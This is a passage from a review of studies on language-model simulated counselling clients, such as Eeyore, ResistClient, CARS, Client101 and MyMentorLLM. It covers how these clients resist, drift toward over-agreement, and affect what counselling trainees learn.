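The simulated therapist in the PATIENTACT tests was almost ideal for this client because its instructions closely matched PATIENTACT's trust rules. Under those rules, the client gains trust when a counsellor respects its resistance, and loses trust when the counsellor uses stock phrases or offers uninvited techniques or reframes. The tests therefore show how the client behaves with a counsellor who rarely gives it a reason to lose trust, whereas a trainee would give it many.

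The test also provides little evidence about over-agreement. The therapist was instructed not to push reframes, so the client had few opportunities to accept one too readily. Graph2Counsel's rule about doubting every suggestion addresses the situation that this test mostly avoided.

All the sessions lasted 15 turns, and nobody tested whether trust carries over to a second session. This matters because the simulator's deepest memories may take more than one session to reach. The cases covered only depression and anxiety, in English, and Sabour and colleagues caution that trust and resistance may work differently in conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder.

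The simulator also never creates clients with a secure attachment style, who find it fairly easy to trust others. Sabour and colleagues left them out partly because language models are cooperative by default and so already resemble them. In the research they cite, about 21% of people in clinical groups are securely attached. A trainee who practised only with PATIENTACT might come to treat an open, trusting client with suspicion.

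## Client models retrained to resist

Guidelines, state modules and hidden memories all leave the language model itself unchanged, which some researchers think limits how realistic a simulated client can be. *Eeyore* (Liu, Brie and colleagues, 2025) argues that training for positive, supportive and safe answers puts "an inherent ceiling" on how well a general-purpose model can portray depression, however careful the prompt. *Beyond Compliance* (Liu and colleagues, a separate team) argues that prompts make clients only superficially difficult. Each team therefore trained a small model further to play clients.

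A fair test of this claim would compare a model before and after retraining, and the strongest model available, all with the same detailed guidelines. If a retrained client has only been shown to beat a model prompted with a bare client profile, the difference may be due to that model's poor prompt.

### Eeyore: learning from real conversations

Eeyore is a retrained version of Llama 3.1 8B. To train it, the researchers searched public collections of conversations between people, including Reddit threads on depression, transcripts of counselling videos and support chats written by crowd workers. They kept 3,042 conversations that showed signs of depression. GPT-4o then wrote a client profile from each one, covering symptoms, habits of thought and resistance to support. Experts who checked a sample accepted 85% of the extracted details.

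The training had three steps:

1. The model learned to predict what the real person wrote or said next, given the profile and the conversation so far.
2. It learned to prefer replies based on the correct profile to replies based on a profile with 30% of the details changed.
3. Ten counsellors and senior psychology students chatted with the model and chose which of two replies sounded more like a real depressed person with that profile. The final round of training used 250 of their choices.

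Eeyore was trained on real conversations, but few of the clients in them were very resistant. GPT-4o rated resistance to support as low in 64% of the clients and high in only 8%. Eeyore could therefore learn how people with depression talk without learning much about how they resist support.

Fifteen counsellors and senior psychology students then talked to Eeyore and to two prompted clients, PATIENT-Ψ and Roleplay-doh, both running on GPT-4o. Eeyore scored highest on all five scales, although not every difference was statistically significant. One of its largest leads was on a scale that gave lower marks to polished replies and to clients who revealed everything at once, which comes close to measuring drift. No scale covered resistance or over-agreement.

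The two clients differ in manner in the published samples. When a tester told the PATIENT-Ψ client that she needed some support, the client agreed at length and asked how to open up to people. When another tester asked Eeyore's client whether she had tried "physical classes", she said no, because she was in an online programme due to covid. Her profile doesn't mention covid, so the detail probably came from the training conversations.

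Both prompted clients had more than a profile. PATIENT-Ψ has guidelines on hesitation and gradual disclosure. Liu and colleagues probably used a weaker version of Roleplay-doh than the original, because they describe using its reply check with the test profile but mention no rules written by counsellors. In the sample, the Roleplay-doh client opens by asking the tester "How are you feeling today?", as if it were the counsellor.

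The researchers did not test Eeyore without the expert choices or without the real conversations, so it is unclear which part of the training helped. They say human ratings were too expensive for such tests and automatic ratings were not sensitive enough. An automatic interviewer had given all three clients similar scores for matching their profiles.

### ResistClient: learning from rewritten sessions

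ResistClient is a version of Qwen3-8B retrained to simulate resistant clients. Counselling datasets contain so little resistance that Liu and colleagues had to create examples. They took 1,849 Chinese counselling sessions from a collection of real conversations and used DeepSeek-V3.2 to find counsellor remarks that might provoke the client, such as direct advice or a reframe. DeepSeek then rewrote the client's reply to show resistance and adjusted up to three later turns to fit. Afterwards, 1,761 sessions contained some resistance.

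The dataset divides resistance into controlling, emotional, defensive, avoidant and compliant types. A client showing compliant resistance is polite but vague, and avoids going deeper. Compliant resistance was the most common type, with 1,277 cases, and controlling resistance was the rarest, with 116. Liu and colleagues connect this pattern to Chinese norms of harmony and respect for authority, so a simulated client trained on these sessions may be too polite for trainees elsewhere.

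Compliant resistance is also easy to confuse with cooperation, as DeepSeek often did at first. After the researchers tightened the definition and added examples, its agreement with counsellors' labels rose from 0.58 to 0.72 (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

In the first training stage, Qwen3-8B learned to imitate the rewritten clients, including the kind of reaction and the reason for it. The second stage used reinforcement learning, which makes replies with high scores more likely. Before each reply, the model wrote down what in the profile might make the client resist, how the client felt at that moment, and how the client would react. Four counsellors scored this reasoning, the reply, and how well the two matched.

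### Better timing, but not more resistance

ResistClient was also in the test with fixed counsellor lines, in which GPT-5.1 timed its resistance better than Qwen3-8B. The prompted models were a strong baseline because they received a full profile, the same reasoning steps and examples in addition to the descriptions of resistance. Counsellors also rated how well the resistance suited the moment.

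| Client | Turns with resistance | Resistant replies that were appropriate | Moments for resistance that the client caught | Counsellors' rating (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | 45% | 37% | 49% | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.1, prompt only | 36% | 59% | 63% | 1.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, first stage only | 39% | 64% | 74% | 1.41 |
| ResistClient | 38% | 70% | 79% | 1.58 |

In these results, the prompted models resisted about as often as the retrained one, which contradicts the strongest form of the claim. The prompted Qwen3-8B resisted more often than the clients in the reference transcripts, although Liu and colleagues describe it as strongly biased towards cooperation. But its resistance was poorly timed. It was right only 37% of the time, compared with about 34% for a client that resisted at random.

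Retraining clearly improved the timing of this small model, and most of the gain came from the first stage. The lead over GPT-5.1 is smaller and harder to interpret. The test sessions came from the same collection as the training data, and the description of the test doesn't mention holding any back from training. Even on new sessions, ResistClient would have an advantage because it learned when DeepSeek tends to insert resistance. DeepSeek itself, playing the client one turn at a time, matched the reference in only 53% of its resistant replies, and resistance at other moments may have been just as realistic.

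The counsellors' ratings have a similar weakness. The same four counsellors checked the dataset, scored the replies used in training and judged the results, so ResistClient had already been trained on their preferences.

A second test used full sessions with a counselling model, SoulChat2.0, and 50 client profiles. The table compares ResistClient with three prompted designs.

| Client | Cooperative turns | Realism (0 to 3) | Fit with profile (0 to 2) |
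|---|---|---|---|
| PATIENT-Ψ | 88% | 1.87 | 1.32 |
| AnnaAgent | 79% | 1.95 | 1.60 |
| Yang and colleagues, low receptivity | 62% | 2.01 | 1.83 |
| ResistClient | 61% | 2.39 | 1.75 |

AnnaAgent's result supports scepticism about prompting. Its prompt describes a client who resists the counsellor and is reluctant to accept help, but the client still cooperated in almost four fifths of its turns. The simulator by Yang and colleagues cooperated about as often as ResistClient and fitted its profiles slightly better, but ResistClient was more realistic.

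The prompted clients were at a disadvantage in this test. They all used the same base model, apparently Qwen3-8B, which had resisted at almost random points in the first test. They also kept their original prompts, which lacked the detailed descriptions of resistance. GPT-5.1 with those descriptions would have been a stronger comparison, but it did not play a client in this test.

### CARS: changing resistance with a prompt

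CARS, the simulator introduced in *When Clients Stop Following*, shows how much prompting can achieve. The paper trains a model to play the counsellor, but the client relies on a long prompt.

The prompt includes beliefs that counselling itself might trigger, such as beliefs about homework, goals or the therapist. At each turn, the model identifies the topic and checks whether it relates to one of these beliefs. It then judges whether the counsellor's approach confirms the belief.

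Suppose a client believes that she will fail at anything difficult, and the counsellor sets a demanding exercise. If the counsellor brushes her worry aside, this confirms her belief, and she becomes defensive or evasive. She may resist less if the counsellor takes the worry seriously and makes the exercise smaller. She cooperates by default on topics that don't trigger such a belief.

Four CBT experts rated 120 conversations in which CARS ran on four models. Average scores for the timing and strength of the resistance ranged from 3.6 to 4.2 out of 5. The experts did not rate any other simulator, so these scores don't show an improvement over simpler prompts.

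With DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the clients and 19 models as counsellor, CARS clients resisted in an average of 38% of turns, against 18% for clients based on PATIENT-Ψ. The PATIENT-Ψ clients are a weak baseline for judging guidelines, because the researchers chose that design to be cooperative. Still, the difference came entirely from how the clients were prompted. The rate for CARS clients also varied from 8% to 67% depending on the counsellor. Nobody compared these rates with those of human clients.

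### Rewarding a patient for staying the same

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, address simulated patients who seem cured after a few turns. They had a small Llama model play patients opposite a model playing the therapist. Llama 3.1 70B checked each patient line against the patient's profile, and the training rewarded lines that did not contradict it.

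With a prompt alone, 66% of the simulated patient's lines were consistent with its profile. Reinforcement learning on whole conversations raised this to 90%. Training the model to imitate a set of model-written dialogues instead reduced consistency to 56%, perhaps because those dialogues contained the faults the researchers wanted to remove. Training it on lines labelled good or bad reduced consistency to 34%.

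The prompted baseline was weak. A typical profile was a few sentences long, and the instructions mainly told the model to stay in character, talk naturally and keep its replies short. They included no guidelines on agreement, pace or clinical language. The choice of model mattered almost as much as the training, since Mistral 7B scored 86% for consistency with the same kind of prompt. Larger models were not necessarily more consistent, as Qwen3-32B scored only 46%.

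A high score does not necessarily mean a realistic client either. One profile describes Henry, a construction manager who hides his feelings behind humour and considers talking about them a waste of time. He deflects the therapist's first four questions, then admits that he is afraid people will find out he is less "put together" than he pretends. The judge marked this line as inconsistent with his profile. For a trainee, such an admission would be the result of patient work, but training the client model to score higher would discourage it. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes.

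### Data, overcorrection and control

Real sessions with difficult clients would be the most useful material for retraining the model. But a counsellor training programme that used its own recordings would need the clients' consent and would have to make sure the model couldn't repeat private details.

ResistClient seems to resist only some of the time. In further tests with eight counselling models, it resisted in 38% to 52% of its turns, depending on the model. But about 95% of the sessions in its dataset contained resistance, so it had few examples of clients who cooperated throughout. Trainees should also practise with clients like these, and none of the tests checked whether ResistClient could play one.

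Retraining also makes it harder for teachers to adjust a client. A teacher who notices that a prompted client thanks the counsellor too often can add a guideline before the next class. If the habit comes from retraining and a guideline doesn't stop it, the teacher needs new examples and someone who can retrain the model. Abdulhai and colleagues' reinforcement learning took about ten hours on at least three high-end graphics processors for each type of role.

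Teachers can still edit a retrained client's profile. Eeyore's profile includes a setting for low, medium or high resistance, but experts rated only how well the client fit its profile overall, so their ratings don't show how well this setting works. None of these studies tested whether a retrained client would follow a teacher's new guideline, such as "Don't accept the first suggestion."

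## What trainees notice and learn

Most of the people who judged the clients described so far were experts or trained annotators. Trainees may find drift harder to recognise because many have met few real clients. A client with obvious faults could still be useful for practice. Only a few studies have looked at what people notice when they use simulated clients, or at whether their counselling improves, and none has varied the client's realism to see how it affects learning.

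### What therapists noticed in Client101

Client101 consists of two simulated clients that run on GPT-4: Alice, who has generalised anxiety disorder, and Luke, who has depression. Cabrera Lozoya and colleagues wrote a prompt for each, describing the client's identity and history. They drew on case descriptions in a psychology textbook, a British clinical guideline, and advice from two colleagues with experience of psychotherapy, then refined the prompts over five meetings with a therapist.

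The testers were 12 clinical psychologists, two psychiatrists and two counsellors, so this study shows what qualified people notice. They held 29 sessions, averaging 43 minutes, and filled in a questionnaire after each one. Of the 15 who talked to Alice, 14 found her story coherent and convincing for someone with anxiety, and about three quarters found the session realistic. But 11 of the 15 thought she seemed too robotic, so at least about half must have held both views. For Luke, over two thirds found the session realistic and nine of 14 found him too robotic.

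The therapists' comments help explain this. One called the client "too ready to engage, overly compliant". Another said that Alice summed up her experiences very clearly and was eager to try anything. Alice also steered the conversation back to her main problem when a therapist led her away from it, which a real client might not do. Luke kept repeating his reason for coming without describing particular situations. Some therapists also found the instant replies unnatural.

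One therapist could not tell whether the compliance of Alice, a simulated client, came from the chatbot or was part of her personality. A trainee would have the same difficulty. Drift can also vary between clients on the same model. One therapist said that Luke, another simulated client, resisted help much as a real depressed client would, and called the session "hard work".

Cabrera Lozoya and colleagues also found significantly fewer negations, such as "no" and "not", in the sessions with Alice than in 42 real online counselling chats with people who had anxiety. The researchers link this to real clients sometimes refusing advice. Counting negations is a crude measure of agreement, since "I'm not sleeping" also contains one, and the counts may include the therapists' words. Sessions with both simulated clients contained more negative emotion words than the real chats, so the simulated clients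 may have overstated their distress while rarely refusing advice.

### Four trainees and Omar

To get trainees' views, Akkurt and colleagues invited 212 students to counsel Omar, the anxious college student played by GPT-4o, for 30 to 40 minutes. Only nine sent in a transcript, and four of those joined a group interview. These four may have been unusually interested in the idea, and two of the three researchers taught on their programme.

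The trainees noticed the drift from realistic behaviour. One described Omar as "the world's most pleasant client", and another said he went along with everything and never challenged them. One trainee said of the pace, "In just a few prompts, I solved all their problems." Trainees also found that the simulated clients lacked the frustration and hesitation of real ones, and one felt that the answers came from a knowledgeable ChatGPT rather than from someone who was struggling.

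These students had already finished a skills course and a five-day residency, and at least one knew from working with teenagers that they hold things back. Someone with no such experience might accept Omar as typical, particularly as some of the trainees found him unsettlingly human.

The transcripts gave a somewhat different impression of Omar's emotions. Akkurt and colleagues found that he named a wide range of feelings, including tension in his shoulders, guilt and fear of disappointing his parents. But the way he wrote showed little sign of them. He always used complete, polished sentences, without slang and with hardly any fillers such as "um".

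In one session, the trainee asked Omar to identify a distorted thought, and he replied that if he made a mistake, everything would fall apart. With some guidance, he recognised this as black-and-white thinking and said that there were "shades of gray". Akkurt and colleagues present the exchange as self-awareness close to that of a human client. We would also expect this response from a simulated client drifting from realistic behaviour, and one trainee suspected that Omar's apparent insight came from "agreeableness". A less sceptical trainee could have mistaken it for evidence of their own skill at CBT.

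The trainees thought a longer prompt would make Omar more realistic, but one objected that this could mean "writing a whole biography before you even start". Akkurt and colleagues recommend telling ChatGPT not to be overly agreeable. They did not test this instruction, and one line may not be enough, since a receptivity setting in the prompt changed little in the earlier results with GPT-3.5.

### Practice alone and practice with feedback

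How much trainees enjoy practising with a simulated client is not a reliable measure of how much they learn. The most direct evidence on learning comes from a Stanford-led experiment, *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with an AI patient, either with or without AI feedback that suggested alternative replies and explained the reasons for them.

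The researchers measured how well the novices used skills such as empathy, reflections and questions before and after practice. They reported the changes as Cohen's d, which measures a difference in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The novices who received feedback improved in their use of reflections and questions, by 0.32 to 0.39. Those who practised without feedback did not improve, and their use of empathy got worse (d = −0.52). The feedback group did better on empathy by 0.72, but given the size of that decline, the gap is probably due more to one group getting worse than to the other improving.

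The novices' own accounts of what they had learned fit these results. Those who received feedback wrote about listening to the patient and validating feelings. Those who didn't still aimed to solve the patient's problem, but had learned to gather more information before making suggestions. Similarly, social work students who counselled Mixtral clients spent more of their sentences on facts than students with human clients did.

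The patients' prompts included rules from experts, unlike Omar's, but practice alone was evidently still not enough. Both groups had the same kind of patient, so the experiment shows what feedback added, but not whether more or less realistic patients would have changed the result. Patients who reacted more clearly to poor replies, for example, might have made practice alone more useful. The experiment also had no group that did not practise, so the fall in empathy might have come from tiredness or from repeating a similar task rather than from anything the patients did.

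### Five weeks in a classroom

In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of practice in a graduate psychotherapy course. The 25 students spoke aloud to simulated patients that ran on OpenAI's voice software. The patients followed expert rules from the Roleplay-doh project, along with some new ones for speech. Again, the researchers did not vary how realistic the patients were.

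After each session, the program randomized whether the student received AI feedback and whether the student reflected on the whole session or on particular replies. The feedback came from a version of Llama 2 13B retrained on experts' comments. Randomizing each session separately allowed a small class to provide many comparisons. The students completed 171 sessions over five weeks and rated how useful the post-session review was after 91 of them.

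Students gave their highest ratings to feedback combined with reflection on particular replies, in which they compared their own words with the AI's suggestion. Its estimated usefulness was 5.90 out of 7, compared with 4.61 for reflecting on the whole session without feedback. In 17 completed reflections of this kind, students combined their original reply with the AI's version ten times, adopted the AI's version five times and kept their original twice.

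However, students who had just done this popular exercise used fewer strong questions in their next session. Louie and colleagues suggest that they may have been trying techniques that the automatic scoring did not cover. The result could also be due to chance. The researchers compared three review activities with the baseline on four skills, and one significant result among 12 comparisons would not be very surprising even if none of the activities had any effect. Either way, the students' ratings did not predict this measure of skill.

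In the final survey, 17 of the 25 students also asked for feedback from the patient's point of view, and one named its absence as the largest shortcoming. Trainees could ask a simulated client for its opinion after a session, but a client that agrees too readily would probably praise them.

### More confident, but more skilled?

Cecil and colleagues randomly assigned 87 psychology students and psychotherapy trainees from Germany and the UK to either four sessions with AI patients or four role-play videos on YouTube. The AI patients were animated figures who answered aloud, using a language model trained by the platform's owner. After each session, the program rated the trainee on five techniques from motivational interviewing. The table shows the average changes, estimated from the published models.

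| Outcome | AI patients | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Overall competence, self-rated (1 to 6) | +0.15 | +0.14 |
| Basic counselling skills, self-rated (1 to 6) | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| Confidence in clinical tasks, self-rated (1 to 10) | +0.37 | +0.56 |
| Insecurity, self-rated (1 to 7) | −0.68 | −1.13 |
| Knowledge of mental disorders (test score, %) | +0.4 | +3.7 |

None of the differences between the groups was significant. The study could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of around 0.6 standard deviations, so it could have missed a modest advantage for either method. The video group also started out more insecure and so had more room to improve, but adjusting for this did not change the overall pattern.

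Trainees felt more competent and less insecure after talking to the AI patients, but did not rate their basic skills, such as asking short and precise questions, any higher. Cecil and colleagues attribute this lack of improvement partly to the patients being cooperative, volunteering information and understanding vague questions, so that trainees had little need to phrase their questions carefully. Some participants said the same.

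That explanation is plausible but must be incomplete, because the video group did not talk to any patient and its members' ratings of their basic skills did not improve either. Participants also disagreed about what made the patients unrealistic. Some complained of very short answers rather than too much disclosure, and said that real patients would say more and ask their own questions.

The most worrying result is that trainees felt significantly better able to deal with difficult client behaviour (+0.24 on a scale from 1 to 6) after four sessions with patients that several people found cooperative. Their confidence may be misplaced, but nobody observed them with a difficult client, so we don't know. The video group gained about as much, so the increase may have come from general familiarity with first sessions.

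### MyMentorLLM: a simulation without learners

In *MyMentorLLM* (Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella, 2026), language models play the patient, the trainee therapist and the supervisor, who scores the session and gives advice. The project therefore provides no evidence about human learning, but it tests one aspect of the patients' realism on recent models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and a version of Gemini 3.1 that processes and produces speech directly.

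Rizzi and colleagues generated 2,100 first sessions in Italian, with simulated patients who had depression, generalised anxiety disorder or borderline personality disorder. To counter drift, they added guidelines to the patient's prompt to disclose gradually and be reticent about sensitive subjects. They also instructed patients to open up when the therapist validated their feelings, and to become defensive, withdraw or leave when the therapist was dismissive or intrusive.

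The test of realism measured the patients' emotional vocabulary, not whether they followed these guidelines. A program counted the words associated with eight emotions and checked which emotions' words appeared more often than chance. Depressed patients used significantly more sadness words than chance in all seven combinations of model and medium. Anxious patients used more anticipation words in all seven and more fear words in five. Patients with borderline personality disorder used more fear and sadness words in all seven and more anger words in five.

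These patterns fit the diagnoses, but a patient who tells the whole story in the first reply and accepts every suggestion could produce the same counts. Even the smallest model produced these patterns, so the measure may not separate good simulated clients from poor ones. Exaggeration could even improve the result, since a depressed patient who uses more sadness words shows a clearer pattern. The GPT-4 clients in Client101 used more negative emotion words than human clients. Rizzi and colleagues had only a general human comparison, a collection of English counselling videos not sorted by diagnosis, and they treat it as a rough guide.

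The simulated trainees' scores raise another doubt. Rizzi and colleagues wrote the simulated trainee's instructions to match the typical skills of 413 real clinicians learning CBT, who had averaged 31 out of 66 on a standard competence scale. In the sessions where both models spoke and listened directly, the simulated trainee averaged 30. In the other six conditions it averaged between 41 and 56, above the usual threshold of 40 for competent therapy. The patient may have been too easy to treat, the trainee model better than instructed, or the supervisor too generous. One model played all three parts in those six conditions, so the scores can't show which of these happened.

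### Are easy clients good for beginners?

Some researchers see a use for an easy client. Rudolph and colleagues thought their Mixtral client's directness could help students who need repetition. A therapist who met both versions of Sam, the guarded teacher, thought the more open one would suit a very new trainee. Akkurt and colleagues' interviews with trainees partly support this view. The trainees valued a private place to make mistakes, and one said preparing with the simulated client calmed their nerves before they met real clients.

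Beginners can also attend to only so much at once. Cecil and colleagues suggest that with the AI patients, their trainees had to manage the software, the conversation and a diagnosis at the same time, while the videos let them concentrate on how a therapist works. Insecurity fell after the first video, but a lasting fall took two sessions with the AI patients. If a cooperative patient is this demanding, a resistant one might overwhelm a novice. But the result could equally support starting with videos and introducing simulated clients later.

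The opposing worry is that easy clients teach bad habits and make trainees overconfident. Cabrera Lozoya and colleagues warn that robotic clients could lead trainees to expect therapy to follow a fixed structure. The decline in empathy among novices who practised alone shows that practice can make trainees less empathic, but it doesn't show that easy clients were the cause. Zhu and colleagues' simulated smokers show more directly how a client could encourage a bad habit, because they usually committed to change even when the counsellor argued with them.

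Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "easy". A client can be talkative, clear about the problem and willing to try things, and still react badly to a dismissive remark. Such a client would spare a beginner long silences and hostility without rewarding poor counselling. The patient guidelines in MyMentorLLM describe a client close to this. Omar and the simulated smokers were easy in a less useful way, because they gave the counsellor little or no sign that anything had gone wrong.

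No trial seems to have compared an easy simulated client with a resistant one and then measured the trainees' skills. Such a trial would need to give both groups the same case, amount of practice and feedback, then test everyone with a human client or actor. The two versions of Sam could be used for this, but the existing study did not test participants' counselling afterwards.
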